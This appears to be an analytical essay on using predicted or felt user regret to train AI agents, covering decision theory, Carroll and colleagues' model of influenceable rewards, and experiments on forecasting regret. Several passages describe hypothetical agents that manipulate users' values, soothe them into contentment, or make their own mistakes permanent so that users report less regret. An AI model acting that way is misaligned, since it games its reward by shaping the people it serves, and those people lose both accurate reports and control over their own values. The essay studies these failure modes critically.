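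Even the weaker principle can lead to worse results, as in Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. In Arntzenius's version, a player can take box A alone or both A and B. Box B contains $1. Box A contains $10 if a predictor who is right 90% of the time expected the player to take only A, and is empty otherwise. Players who take only A get $9 on average, and those who take both get $2. But whatever is in box A, a player who took it alone will wish they had taken the extra dollar too. Avoiding foreseeable regret therefore means taking both boxes, which leaves the player $7 poorer on average. Arntzenius considers this objection and dismisses it. The case is contrived, but it is a reason not to assume that avoiding regret always leads to good results, even when nobody's values change.

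Pruss (2025), in *An immediate regret principle*, finds it plausible that a decision is irrational if merely learning that one has made it would make regret rational. He then points out that regret can be unavoidable, for instance if a predictor always puts the money in the box it expects the person to leave. Joyce, in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, discusses similar cases and disagrees with Arntzenius about how much potential regrets matter. Joyce argues that people should consider all the available information about what their acts would cause before making a binding choice.

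Regret can also be temporary. *Avoiding regrets* (Pruss, 2023) discusses the Cable Guy paradox, in which a technician is equally likely to come in the morning or the afternoon, and someone bets on the morning. As the morning begins to pass without a visit, the afternoon looks more likely, so the person is sure to wish at some point that they had bet the other way, although the two bets were equally good. Pruss reports Clare Pruss's suggestion that only final regrets should count. A volunteer may regret signing up for an onerous job the whole time they are doing it and be glad afterwards that they did. If an agent had signed them up, a regret label collected halfway through the job would train the agent against a choice the volunteer was later glad about.

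### Being glad of a bad decision

People often decide what to do by asking what they will be glad to have done. Harman was once choosing between working on a paper and going to a film, realised that she would be glad the next day if she had worked, and concluded, seemingly with good reason, that she should work. A fourteen-year-old considering having a child could reason in the same way. If she conceives now, she will love the child and be glad she did, but Harman thinks the girl should wait.

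The girl's later gladness needn't rest on a mistake. As a mother, she may accept that her life would have gone better if she had waited and still reasonably prefer what happened, because she loves her child, who would otherwise not exist. She doesn't have that reason before conceiving, because she doesn't yet love the child. Harman concludes that a preference can be reasonable later and unreasonable now, even if the person foresees it and will be no worse informed when she has it. She makes the same argument about parents deciding whether to give a deaf baby a cochlear implant. If they decline, they will love the adult whom deafness has helped to shape, and will reasonably not wish that person different. Harman believes they should still choose the implant, though she acknowledges this is controversial.

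In both examples, people will probably be glad whichever option they choose. Harman also argues against choosing the option that would make them gladder, using the case of a mother of four who is barely managing to balance work, family and money. A fifth child would leave her and her other children considerably worse off. But she will be intensely glad if she has the child and only mildly glad if she doesn't, because love stirs stronger feelings than prudence. An agent trained to maximise later gladness would recommend having the fifth child.

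Wallace extends this idea to a person's whole past. In *Précis of The View from Here* (Wallace, 2016), he defines *all-in regret* as a preference that things had gone otherwise, and *affirmation* as a preference that they had not. People who affirm something they love are committed to affirming whatever was necessary for it to exist. He calls this the *affirmation dynamic*. For example, Bernard Williams's version of the painter Gauguin abandons his family for his art and later can't regret it. Wallace thinks this inability does nothing to justify the decision. He concludes that the dynamic may even commit people to affirming historical atrocities without which those they love would never have been born.

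All these cases concern gladness, or the absence of regret. If they are right, an agent shouldn't treat a lack of regret labels as proof that its actions served people well. Regret itself may be more reliable. Harman considers the principle that someone should do a thing if they would be glad to have done it and would regret not doing it. None of her cases refutes this, but it would fail if there were *reasonable aversions*, experiences that made it reasonable to wish one had not done what was in fact best. She considers torture, but can't find a clear example. If someone endured torture to save their child's life, for instance, it doesn't seem that they could reasonably regret it. She leaves open whether reasonable aversions exist.

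Harman thinks that future gladness is usually a good reason to believe one should do something, unless a *defeater* applies. Her partial list of defeaters includes misleading evidence, unreasonable gladness, love for someone, and an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. The last two don't apply to most of an agent's errands, such as booking a hotel, but they are much more likely to matter if a user asks an agent to send a resignation letter, end a lease or apply for a job abroad.

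### Choices that change the chooser

Paul (2015) argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* that some experiences teach people things they could not have learned any other way. Her example is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour, but learns what red looks like only when she leaves. Paul calls such experiences *epistemically transformative*. Experiences that change what it is like to be someone, perhaps by replacing their core preferences, are *personally transformative*. Having a first child is usually both. Paul concludes that people who decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like are not choosing rationally, whichever way they decide.

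This strengthens the first premise of the argument for a regret target, since the later self may know something that the earlier self could not. A trained model could learn from the reports of many parents instead of having to imagine parenthood, but another of Paul's examples shows the limits of such reports. In *Transformative Experience* (Paul, 2014), a person gets one chance to become a vampire. All their friends and relatives have already done it and say it is amazing. A model trained on enough of these testimonials could predict with almost perfect accuracy that the new vampire would have no regrets. The person would still have reason to hesitate, because everyone who recommends the change is judging it by values that the change may have given them.

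To separate the two kinds of regret, it can help to ask whether the earlier user would have given a different instruction if they had known what the later user knows. If so, the regret comes from new information. The user who lost the grandmother's pictures would have told the agent to keep them, so the action was a mistake by the user's values at both times. This kind of regret supports using predicted regret as a training target. Developers could estimate some of it without waiting years, by showing users the relevant facts before the agent acts and recording how many change their instructions. If not, the regret comes from changed values, and a training target needs a rule for whose values count, and when. Paul's cases are difficult because the person gains the information and the new values together, and nobody can give the earlier self one without the other.

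Pettigrew offers such a rule in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2017), where he asks whether people should decide by their present values, their future values or some mixture. His answer is a weighted average of the values of a person's past, present and future selves. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) applies the idea to governments that steer people's choices, which makes it useful for thinking about agents. The paper gives two examples of someone deciding whether to adopt a child, with numbers for how much the person values each possible life at each time.

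| Case and time | Value of child-free life | Value of life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent, before deciding | 12 | 8 |
| Happy Parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Happy Parent, after not adopting | 12 | 8 |
| Unhappy Parent, before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |
| Unhappy Parent, after not adopting | 120 | 128 |

Suppose the present self gives itself three-quarters of the weight and the future self one-quarter. Adopting then scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38 for Happy Parent, while staying child-free scores 12. Adopting scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99 for Unhappy Parent, while staying child-free scores 120. So Happy Parent should adopt, despite preferring at the time to stay child-free, and Unhappy Parent should stay child-free, despite wanting to adopt.

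A regret target would do worse. Happy Parent will have no regrets either way, so predicted regret can't be used to choose between the options. Unhappy Parent will have no regrets after adopting, because they will then value being a parent at 12 and being child-free at 8. After staying child-free they will feel slight regret, because they will value being child-free at 120 and being a parent at 128. An agent that minimised regret would therefore recommend adoption, leaving the user with a life they value at 12 instead of 120. Requiring approval both before and after wouldn't help, since Unhappy Parent would approve of adopting at both times. If Pettigrew's verdict is right, this is a counterexample to the principle that Harman left open. Regret depends on how a person's life compares with the alternatives as they now see them, so they can have little regret about a life they value little if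 the alternatives look even worse. A hindsight rating of the life itself would at least reflect the difference between 12 and 120.

The exact weights hardly matter in these examples. Happy Parent should adopt unless the present self gets more than about 97% of the weight, and Unhappy Parent should stay child-free unless the present self gets more than about 93%. It is harder to say whether a parent's 128 and a child-free person's 12 are on the same scale. Arntzenius notes that some people think comparisons of desirability across time make no sense. Pettigrew admits that an outsider may struggle to discover someone's weights, and that many people have never settled on any.

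### When the adviser can shape the later self

In the philosophers' examples, values change because of love, work or age. An AI system can also change them, and training may reward it for doing so. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by extending the *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical description of a series of choices. Ordinarily, an action *a* in state *s* leads to a new state *s′* and earns a reward *R(s, a, s′)*. Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ, for the person's cognitive state, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward becomes *R*<sub>θ</sub>*(s, a, s′)*, so the same person can score the same event differently at different times. The system's actions can also change θ.

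In Carroll and colleagues' simplest example, a system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially scores the conspiracy content −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores it 100. No policy is best by both his original and his later standards, a situation they call *normatively ambiguous*. If Bob scores each step according to his views at the time, three steps of conspiracy content total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and converting him is the best policy over that period or any longer one.

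If the system instead maximises *final reward*, which scores every step by Bob's views at the end, converting him is worthwhile even when there is only one step. Carroll and colleagues describe this objective as placing no limits on influence, because Bob's earlier objections don't count. They consider standard training on human feedback similar, since people judge a model's answers after reading them. Ratings given months later would leave even more time for influence.

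A regret target is indifferent between converting Bob and leaving him alone, because he wouldn't regret either outcome, while final reward favours conversion. But indifference is weak protection, and in another of the paper's examples a regret target favours changing the user. Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for fast food. One evening she asks for a burger. If the assistant refuses, she may resent it that night, and if it gives in, she may regret the meal the next day. But if it has spent weeks soothing her worries about her health, she can eat the burger and regret nothing. An agent trained only to minimise regret would therefore learn to soothe her. It could do this without hiding the consequences, since Alice could know everything about her diet and be sincerely content.

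Judging everything by the user's initial values doesn't solve the problem. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will work to keep him one, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. A system that follows his initial wishes will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though each step is worth −10 by his new values. Using the values the user would have had without the system doesn't help either, because poetry would still be the best choice by those values. This option also gives up any improvement the system could bring about, which is the purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot.

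Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either rewards undesirable influence or is too cautious. Their own cautious proposal, ParetoUD, allows a policy only if every version of the person the system could bring about would like it at least as much as the system doing nothing. From the policies that pass, it selects one that can't be improved for any version without making another worse off. In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only policy that passes.

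The examples are small and invented, and the model assumes that researchers already know how people's values respond to the system. The examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would. For everyday errands, the cautious rule might be less restrictive than it sounds. All of a traveller's possible future selves want the flight to be on the right day, so an agent could still book it. The rule would restrict the agent mainly when a user's possible future selves disagree, which is also when forecasts of regret are least reliable.

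### Choosing to risk regret

A person may expect to regret something and want to do it anyway. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Fernando's pension scheme lets him make a binding commitment to donate 10% of his payments to effective charities once he retires. Fernando wants to do this, but knows that by then he will prefer to give the money to his children. If an agent predicted his regret and refused to submit the form, its forecast would be accurate, but it would have overruled him on a decision that was his to make. Similarly, patients can consent to irreversible surgery knowing that some people regret it.

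People can also value a choice partly because it was their own. Paul argues, in a passage Rushton quotes in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, that living authentically partly means learning to live with the effects of one's choices, including those that bring hardship. Sometimes a person can't avoid regret. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Cheragh, has an idea for a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise and she will wish she hadn't, but if she doesn't, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. An agent that refused every action likely to cause regret couldn't help her with either choice.

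The best reply to the autonomy objection is to train on users' regret about what the agent did, rather than regret about their own choice. Pettigrew suggests asking people who were nudged into a choice whether they are glad of the nudge, as well as whether they are glad of the choice. Someone who wants to make their own decisions might be happy with the result and still object to the nudge. For an agent, the equivalent question would be whether the user wishes it had refused, paused or asked. At seventy, Fernando might want his money back but still not wish that an agent had blocked his younger self. Training an agent on this kind of regret would teach it to respect such choices.

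This reply is incomplete because it again lets the later self decide. The retired Fernando might well wish that the agent had stopped him. Pettigrew's test for nudges therefore requires approval both before and after the nudge, using the weighted values of all the person's selves. A simpler safeguard is to use predicted regret to decide what to tell the user, and leave the decision to them. The agent could tell Fernando that many people in his position later want the money for their families. If he signs anyway, he does so with all the information the agent had. If he feels the regret he expected at seventy, it shouldn't count as the agent's failure in training.

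A warning interrupts the user and can also influence their values, so rewarding an agent for preventing regret would give it an incentive to make its warnings frightening. Philosophers have not settled how to weigh these considerations. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021) observes that philosophers have discussed at length what changing preferences mean for rational choice but have hardly considered what they mean for autonomy.

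## Experiments on predicted and felt regret

The philosophical arguments mostly assume that people can predict what they will regret and that their regret reflects how well they chose. Psychologists have tested both assumptions. In a typical experiment, some participants imagine that a choice has gone badly and predict how much regret they would feel. Others make the choice, learn that it has gone badly, and report how much regret they feel. This work belongs to *affective forecasting*, the study of how well people predict their own feelings.

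Felt regret takes time to collect, so it would be convenient for a developer to ask users how much regret they anticipate and train on that instead. A developer who waits for felt regret needs to know what affects it apart from the agent's choice.

### Near misses

People expect to feel more regret if they miss a plane by five minutes than by an hour, because it is easier to imagine having caught it. *Looking forward to looking backward* (Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues, 2004) found that people overestimate how much more regret a near miss causes. In one study, students entered a contest modelled on the television show *The Price Is Right*. Each student ranked some household products by price in two different ways and submitted one of the rankings, hoping to win a Harvard T-shirt worth about $40. Losers learned either that their other ranking was correct (a near miss) or that both were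 wrong. Students who only imagined losing expected a near miss to cause more regret, but students who actually had a near miss felt no more regret than the other losers.

Subway riders made the same mistake. Before their train came, they expected to feel more regret and blame themselves more if they missed it narrowly. But riders who had just missed a train narrowly reported no more regret than those who had missed one by a wide margin. Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues suggest that people are better at avoiding self-blame than they realise, so those who pay to avoid future regret may not need to.

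*Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect* (Sevdalis and Harvey, 2007) found a similar error in a negotiation. People who made reasonably high offers and then unexpectedly failed to get a deal felt less regret than they had predicted. In a second study, students whose coursework earned higher marks than they expected had overestimated how much they would rejoice but, if anything, slightly underestimated their regret. Sevdalis and Harvey advise people to discount both the regret and the rejoicing they anticipate, although the second study gives little support for discounting regret.

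The error also appears in a version of the Monty Hall game rigged so that every player lost. A player picks one of three doors, sees a goat behind one of the others, and decides whether to switch to the remaining door. Fifty-one students at Central Washington University forecast an average regret of 4.22 on a seven-point scale and then reported 4.01. A separate group of 49, who played without forecasting, reported 3.52. Making a forecast may therefore pull later reports towards it, which is a reason not to ask the same user for both a forecast and a later report.

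Most of the students' error was in predicting the emotional side of regret, such as wanting to kick themselves. They were close to right about the cognitive side, such as believing that another option would have been better. In a follow-up experiment, before forecasting their regret, some students wrote about how they would feel if they lost, and others wrote about what they would think. The first group greatly overestimated their regret, while the second group's forecasts did not differ significantly from the regret of students who actually played and lost. However, each group had fewer than 30 people, and the test statistics imply that about a third of the error remained in the second group. Asking users whether they would think another action had been wiser may still be better than asking how bad they would feel.

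### The opposite result

Fernandez-Duque and Landers found that people can also underestimate regret. In their version of the pricing game, players who suffered a near miss marked their regret at an average of 145 millimetres on a 225-millimetre line, while those who only imagined one marked 104. After a clear loss, the two groups hardly differed, at 66 and 69. Those who imagined losing knew that no money was at stake, which might have lowered their forecasts. But another small group, who expected to play for the prize, forecast only 87 for a near miss.

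Fernandez-Duque and Landers point to two differences between their experiment and the earlier contest. Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues promised losers a consolation prize, a Harvard decal worth about a dollar, and waited three minutes before asking about regret. Fernandez-Duque and Landers offered no consolation prize and asked for ratings at once. A small prize gives people a way to see a loss as a minor win, and three minutes gives them time to do it. The subway riders could earn a little money by answering the questionnaire, which may have had the same effect as the decal.

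Their result depends partly on which participants they excluded. They recruited 92 people but analysed only 69, because the others doubted that the games were fair or that anyone would be paid. Doubt was most common after a real near miss, where 12 of 30 players were sceptical. Those 12 reported an average regret of 95, so including them would lower the felt average from 145 to about 125 and roughly halve the gap with the forecasts. Excluding people who thought the game was rigged is reasonable, since they had no bad choice to regret. But their doubts may have been a reaction to the outcome, because deciding that a game was rigged is one way to escape regret.

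The participants' later behaviour supports the ratings. They then played a game with ten face-down cards, nine worth a dollar each and one that would lose them everything. After turning over as many cards as they had planned, they could stop or try one more. Among those who had actually had a near miss, 78% stopped, compared with 33% of those who had imagined one. After a clear loss, about half stopped in each group. Regret can evidently affect the next decision, so a user who regrets one task may be unusually cautious about the next, however well the agent performs.

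Fernandez-Duque and Landers also cite evidence that people underestimate how much they will regret following bad advice and overestimate how much they will regret rejecting good advice. Both errors would make people too willing to follow advice. A developer couldn't correct users' forecasts by scaling them all down, because the direction of the error depends on the kind of choice, how soon people answer, and whether they have something to console them.

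### How the question affects the answer

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argue that the usual way of asking people to predict their feelings makes them look worse at it than they are. Researchers typically ask participants to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general". After the event, they ask how happy the participants are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine and colleagues suspected that people took the first question to be about the event and the second to be about their lives.

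Researchers surveyed 394 students who supported either Barack Obama or John McCain in the 2008 US presidential election. Three weeks before the vote, the students predicted how happy they would be if Obama won. When the researchers later asked how happy they were in general, both groups appeared to have exaggerated how the result would affect them. When the researchers asked how happy they were about Obama's victory, McCain's supporters had been about right and Obama's had slightly underestimated their happiness. In a further study, 75% of students who received the general forecasting question said they had taken it to mean how they would feel when they thought about the election result. In a study of exam grades, adding two questions to clarify the meaning cut the error by two thirds among students whose grades were lower than they had expected.

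Levine and colleagues then combined 84 studies in a meta-analysis. They measured overestimation in standard deviations, which describe how much people's answers vary. When researchers asked a general question after a delay, people had overestimated the strength of their feelings by 0.80 standard deviations on average. When researchers asked about the event itself, the average overestimate was 0.37 after a delay and almost zero immediately afterwards. The 0.37 was not significantly different from zero, but few studies had asked about the event itself after a delay, so this is weak evidence that such forecasts are accurate.

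The explanation fits the research on happiness better than the research on near misses. The meta-analysis gives the subway study an error of 0.81, one of the larger figures for regret, even though the researchers questioned riders right after they missed their trains, when they could hardly have forgotten the event. Sevdalis and Harvey's two studies have errors of 0.41 and 0.16, while Fernandez-Duque and Landers has an error of −0.36, an underestimate. Wording probably explains some but not all of the disagreement.

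When measuring regret about an agent's actions, it is safer to ask about a named action, for example "Do you wish the agent had not sent that email?" The answer to a general question about how things are going would also reflect everything else in the user's week. But naming the action also brings it to mind. A user who has hardly thought about the email since it was sent may report real regret when asked, and the answer will exaggerate how much the email has affected their life.

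### Size and order

This exaggeration may not matter much if the agent only needs to know which of two actions the user would regret more. Suppose a user forecasts a regret of 8 for sending an email at once, 6 for sending it after a quick summary, and 2 for showing the draft first. They would in fact feel regrets of 4, 3 and 1. Each forecast is double the felt regret, but the order is the same. A reward model trained on comparisons between pairs of actions would learn the same ranking from either set of numbers.

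Psychologists measure the accuracy of these forecasts in two ways. *Absolute accuracy* is the difference between the forecast and the feeling. *Relative accuracy* is the correlation between them. A correlation of 0 means the forecasts are no guide to who will feel more, and 1 means they are a perfect guide. Mathieu and Gosling drew this distinction in a 2012 meta-analysis. According to *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting* (Christophe and Hansenne, 2021), people misjudge how strongly events will affect them but are reasonably good at predicting which events will make them happy or unhappy.

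"Reasonably good" may overstate how well forecasts track feelings. Levine and colleagues report that the average correlation in Mathieu and Gosling's meta-analysis of 16 studies was 0.28. If forecasts and feelings both follow the usual bell curve, this means that when two people make different forecasts, the one who predicts the stronger feeling will have it about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the election study, the correlation was 0.30 for the general question and 0.89 for the specific one. On the same assumption, a correlation of 0.89 would raise the 59% to about 85%. But the specific question was easy because people could predict much of their answer from whether they supported Obama. For exam grades, where there were no opposing camps, the correlation for the specific question was only 0.31.

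These figures compare one person with another, but an agent needs to compare several actions for the same person. If one user rates every annoyance a 9 and another never goes above 3, the correlation between people will be weaker even if both rank their own options perfectly. Christophe and Hansenne asked 295 people about a real event in their own lives, such as signing for a new home or dining with a mother-in-law, four weeks in advance and again within eight hours of its end. Forecasts and feelings were closely related, and on a ten-point scale the events felt about half a point better than people had expected, with a larger gap for negative events. But each person forecast only one event, and the question was about satisfaction rather than regret. A more direct test for agents would have each user forecast their regret about many small decisions and later report how much they felt.

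There is also little recent work on regret itself. Patel and Urry (2024), in *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors*, reviewed studies published from 2019 to 2023 and found only one that measured regret. They describe the overall evidence for forecasting errors as mixed.

An agent that has to weigh regret against something else needs accurate estimates of its size as well as an accurate ranking. In the ticket example, forecasts that were double the felt regret would lead the agent to interrupt the user at any cost up to $120, when the limit should be $60. A developer could correct a constant exaggeration with a modest number of felt-regret reports. The subway riders' near-miss error is harder to correct because it also affects the ranking. They expected a narrow miss to feel worse than a wide one, but the two felt much the same. An agent trained on their forecasts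 would spend money or effort specifically to avoid near misses, with no benefit the riders would notice.

### Good decisions that turn out badly

Felt regret avoids these forecasting errors, but it depends on luck as well as on the choice. In 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked 20 students to evaluate a series of medical decisions, including some that differed only in who made them and how they turned out. The students rated the same decision more highly when it had succeeded, an effect called outcome bias. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) found the same effect in an online study of 692 people.

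Participants read about a 55-year-old man whose heart condition had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. In some versions the patient decided to go ahead, and in others his physician did. Each participant learned whether the operation had succeeded or failed, and rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure, although everyone knew the odds and the decision was the same.

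Baron and Hershey's students had seen both outcomes and could try to be consistent. Aiyer and colleagues showed each person only one outcome, which is closer to the position of a user who sees only how an agent's action turned out. Only 44 participants said that the outcome should not count. Even their ratings averaged 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure, so telling users to ignore the outcome probably wouldn't fully remove its effect.

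Ratings also depended on who made the decision. Participants rated the physician and the patient about equally after a success, but after a failure they gave the patient 0.90 and the physician only 0.45. People may judge a failed decision more harshly when someone made it on another person's behalf, as an AI agent does. This result comes from only one medical scenario, and the participants were judging strangers' decisions, not reporting regret about their own.

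A traveller whose trip is cancelled is right to think that the flexible ticket would have been better. Felt regret is a comparison of outcomes, and in that sense it isn't biased. But the traveller would be mistaken to blame the agent for buying the cheap ticket when the trip had an 80% chance of going ahead. A training method that treats each regret label as a judgment of the decision builds in the same mistake.

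Averaging over many labels can remove much of the effect of luck, but only if lucky and unlucky users are equally likely to respond. Suppose 100 users buy the non-refundable ticket, and 80 of the trips go ahead. If all 20 users with cancelled trips report regret, but only 8 of the other 80 report being content, 71% of the labels will be reports of regret about a ticket that was the best buy.

### Acting and holding back

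Regret also depends on whether someone acted or left things as they were. In an example from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, one investor loses out by switching shares and another loses the same amount by keeping his. Most people expect the investor who switched to feel more regret. Aiyer and colleagues also cite research showing that people regret failed actions more than failed inactions.

One explanation is that the usual course of events is easy to imagine. Fernandez-Duque and Landers note that most people intuitively expect bad choices to cause the most regret when they are unusual. If so, what counts as holding back will vary between users. Someone who reads every email before it goes out may particularly regret one the agent sent on its own. Someone who has let the agent send emails for a year may regret the one time they insisted on rewriting a message and missed a deadline.

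In the long run, though, people tend to regret inaction more than action, a pattern that Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec described in the 1990s. People can often fix the results of an action or find something good in it. They have more trouble accepting a missed opportunity, because they can go on imagining how well it would have gone. For example, people regret the apologies they didn't make more than those they did. Yet they overestimate how badly an apology will go.

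The ranking could therefore depend on when a developer collects the labels. Suppose a user asks an agent to send an apology to an estranged friend, and the agent can send it or suggest waiting. A day later, the user might rate their regret at 6 if the apology was sent and 3 if they waited. Five years later, the ratings might be 1 and 5. A developer couldn't correct the early labels by rescaling them, because the order of the two options has reversed.

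Agents' records would make this worse. An agent logs the emails it sends and the purchases it makes, and a developer can ask the user about each one. The log has no entry for an invitation that the agent could have accepted but never mentioned. Unless someone asks specifically about missed opportunities, the labels will contain many regrets about actions and few about inaction.

### Making peace with a choice

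People also reduce their regret by changing how they see the result. Voters notice the strengths of a candidate they opposed once that candidate has won, and applicants notice a college's weaknesses once it has rejected them. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, call the ways people do this a *psychological immune system*. They describe an experiment in which people were less upset by unflattering personality feedback from a computer than by the same feedback from a clinician, presumably because a machine's opinion is easier to dismiss. People who only imagined the feedback didn't foresee how they would console themselves, and expected to be equally upset by both.

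According to Gilbert and Ebert, people start to make peace with a bad result mainly when they can't change it. Someone who finds a date boring looks for another person to date, but someone who finds a spouse boring looks for the spouse's good qualities. This implies that people who can still reverse a choice will keep looking for faults in it and end up less satisfied, even if they never reverse it.

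Gilbert and Ebert taught photography to 64 Harvard students. Each student photographed things that were meaningful to them at the university, printed two of the pictures, and had to give one print away. Some students had a few days to change their minds, and the experimenter promised to phone them before the deadline. For the others the choice was final, because the print was about to be sent to England. The students rated their preference between the two prints before choosing, about three days later, and again after about eleven days.

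The analysis of students' actual feelings compared 13 whose choice of print was final with 12 who could still swap. Only one student swapped, and the researchers excluded that student from the comparison. Over the first three days, the students with a final choice came to prefer the print they had kept by a greater margin than the others did. After eleven days, when nobody could swap any longer, the difference remained but was only marginally significant. Having the option to swap may therefore reduce people's satisfaction with their choice even after the option expires. Another 30 students, who predicted their feelings, expected the chance to swap to make no difference.

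In a second experiment, Gilbert and Ebert ruled out the possibility that the students with a final choice had simply chosen more carefully. Sixty students ranked nine art posters and chose between their third and fourth favourites to take home. The students learned only afterwards whether they could exchange the poster during the next month. Fifteen minutes later, those who could not exchange their poster had moved it up their rankings by an average of 0.71 places, while those who could had hardly moved it. As in the first experiment, students who forecast their reactions expected no such difference.

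In the last experiment, the researchers described both versions of the poster study to 89 students and asked which they would rather take part in. Two thirds picked the version that allowed an exchange, which had left people less satisfied, and 84% thought the average student would pick it too.

These are neat experiments, but the evidence is thin. The two comparisons of what people really felt involved only 25 and 29 students, and both results only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers also measured liking rather than regret. Someone who likes a poster more will probably regret it less, but they didn't check. The students had very little at stake, since both photographs were their own favourites and the third- and fourth-ranked posters were nearly as good as each other. Gilbert and Ebert accept that being able to change one's mind may well increase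 satisfaction when the consequences are unclear and a dreadful mistake is possible, as with a job, a home or a marriage. They add that people may also enjoy knowing that they have the option.

### Could a regret target favour irreversible actions?

If the finding extends to regret, it creates a problem for agents. Suppose 100 users ask an agent to delete old photos. The agent can erase them immediately, or it can keep a copy the user can recover for a month. Five users will discover within the month that they need some of the photos back. The table gives invented figures for each group's felt regret on a ten-point scale.

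| Agent's action | 95 users who don't need the photos | 5 users who need some back | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase at once | 1 | 9 | 1.40 |
| Keep a copy for a month | 2 | 1 | 1.95 |

The 95 users feel slightly worse if the agent keeps a copy, because they go on wondering whether to recover the photos. Keeping a copy protects the other five from a serious loss, but the first group is so much larger that erasing the photos gives a lower average. An agent trained to minimise average felt regret would therefore learn to erase them. With these figures, it would do so as long as fewer than one user in nine needed the photos back.

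Most of the other targets would instead favour keeping a copy of the photos. If users resembled the students who read about the poster study, most would say in advance that they wanted the copy. Calculated regret would also favour it, since a spare copy is almost no burden and losing the only copy is a great loss to five people. So would a convex Q that squares each person's regret before averaging, which gives 5.00 for erasing the photos and 3.85 for keeping a copy. But this last result depends on how strong the five users' regret is. If they had partly come to terms with their loss and reported a 7, erasing the photos would have the lower average again, at 3.40.

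The regret target has some merit here. When the stakes are as low as a choice between two posters, the option to exchange may be a nuisance, and an agent that picks a decent one and makes the choice final may be doing the user a favour. Most people's stated preference for keeping the option open would then be a forecasting error, and training on felt regret would correct it. The target is supposed to do better than asking people what they want in cases like this.

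But the same reasoning applies when the agent has chosen badly. A user who can return an unsuitable laptop will examine its faults and report them, while one who can't has a reason to decide that the keyboard isn't so bad. The label from the user who can't return it will show less regret, even though the laptop is the same and that user has lost the chance of a refund. An agent could therefore lower felt regret by making its own mistakes permanent, without deceiving anyone, much as the assistant in the fast-food example could lower it by soothing Alice's worries about her health.

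The strength of this incentive would depend on how well people adapt to serious losses, which experiments with posters can't show. Someone who grows fond of a third-favourite print may not make peace with losing the only pictures of their grandmother. If felt regret stays high after grave, permanent mistakes, a regret target would still penalise the worst irreversible actions, and the incentive would apply only to minor ones. If people adapt to grave mistakes as well, low regret would be weak evidence that an irreversible action had served them.

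## Follow-up studies of irreversible medical choices

Some patients choose operations that surgeons can't fully undo, and researchers have asked such patients about regret since at least the 1980s, sometimes more than fifteen years after the operation. These studies come closer than laboratory experiments to showing whether people eventually accept grave, permanent mistakes, which psychologists can't ethically inflict. The patients' answers measure the regret people feel about choices with real stakes. They also give a rough idea of how long a developer might have to wait for regret labels and how predictable those labels are.

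### The Decision Regret Scale

Many of these studies use the Decision Regret Scale, a questionnaire of five statements about one past decision. Brehaut, O'Connor and colleagues (2003) tested it in *Validation of a Decision Regret Scale* because they could find no reliable measure of regret after health care decisions. Patients respond to each statement on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict* describes the scoring. Researchers reverse the answers to the two unfavourable statements, so that 1 becomes 5, then subtract 1 from each answer, multiply by 25 and take the average. The result runs from 0 (no regret) to 100.

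The table scores two invented patients, with the statements slightly reworded.

| Statement | Patient A | Points | Patient B | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The decision was right | Agree | 25 | Agree | 25 |
| I regret the choice | Disagree | 25 | Disagree | 25 |
| I would choose the same again | Agree | 25 | Agree | 25 |
| The choice did me a lot of harm | Disagree | 25 | Strongly agree | 100 |
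| The decision was wise | Agree | 25 | Agree | 25 |
| **Score** | | **25** | | **40** |

Patient A is content but never chooses a "strongly" answer, and scores 25. Researchers often treat 25 as the border of serious regret, but they disagree about which side it falls on. *Prevalence of long-term decision regret and associated risk factors* (Andersen, Butler and colleagues, 2023) counts scores from 5 to 25 as mild regret, while *Predicting 6-month decisional regret among family surrogate decision-makers of ICU patients* (Gong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) counts 25 and above as high regret. Patient B denies any regret and would make the same choice again, but the harm item alone raises the score into Andersen and colleagues' "moderate to strong" band.

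Little evidence supports the Decision Regret Scale's cut-off for serious regret. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Psychometric Evaluation of the Chinese Version of the Decision Regret Scale*, tested it on 704 hospital patients in Guangdong. They had no independent measure of serious regret, so they checked how well the scores identified patients who screened positive for depression. A score of 25 worked best, but the scale distinguished those patients from the rest only modestly better than chance, and Xu and colleagues advise caution in using the cut-off.

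In the original validation, patients in four groups answered the five items consistently. *Cronbach's alpha*, which approaches 1 when the items in a questionnaire rise and fall together, was between 0.81 and 0.92. Regret scores correlated with satisfaction with the decision at −0.40 to −0.60. Even at −0.60, the two measures share only about a third of their variation, so a regret label may contain information that a general hindsight rating doesn't, although some of the unshared variation will be measurement error.

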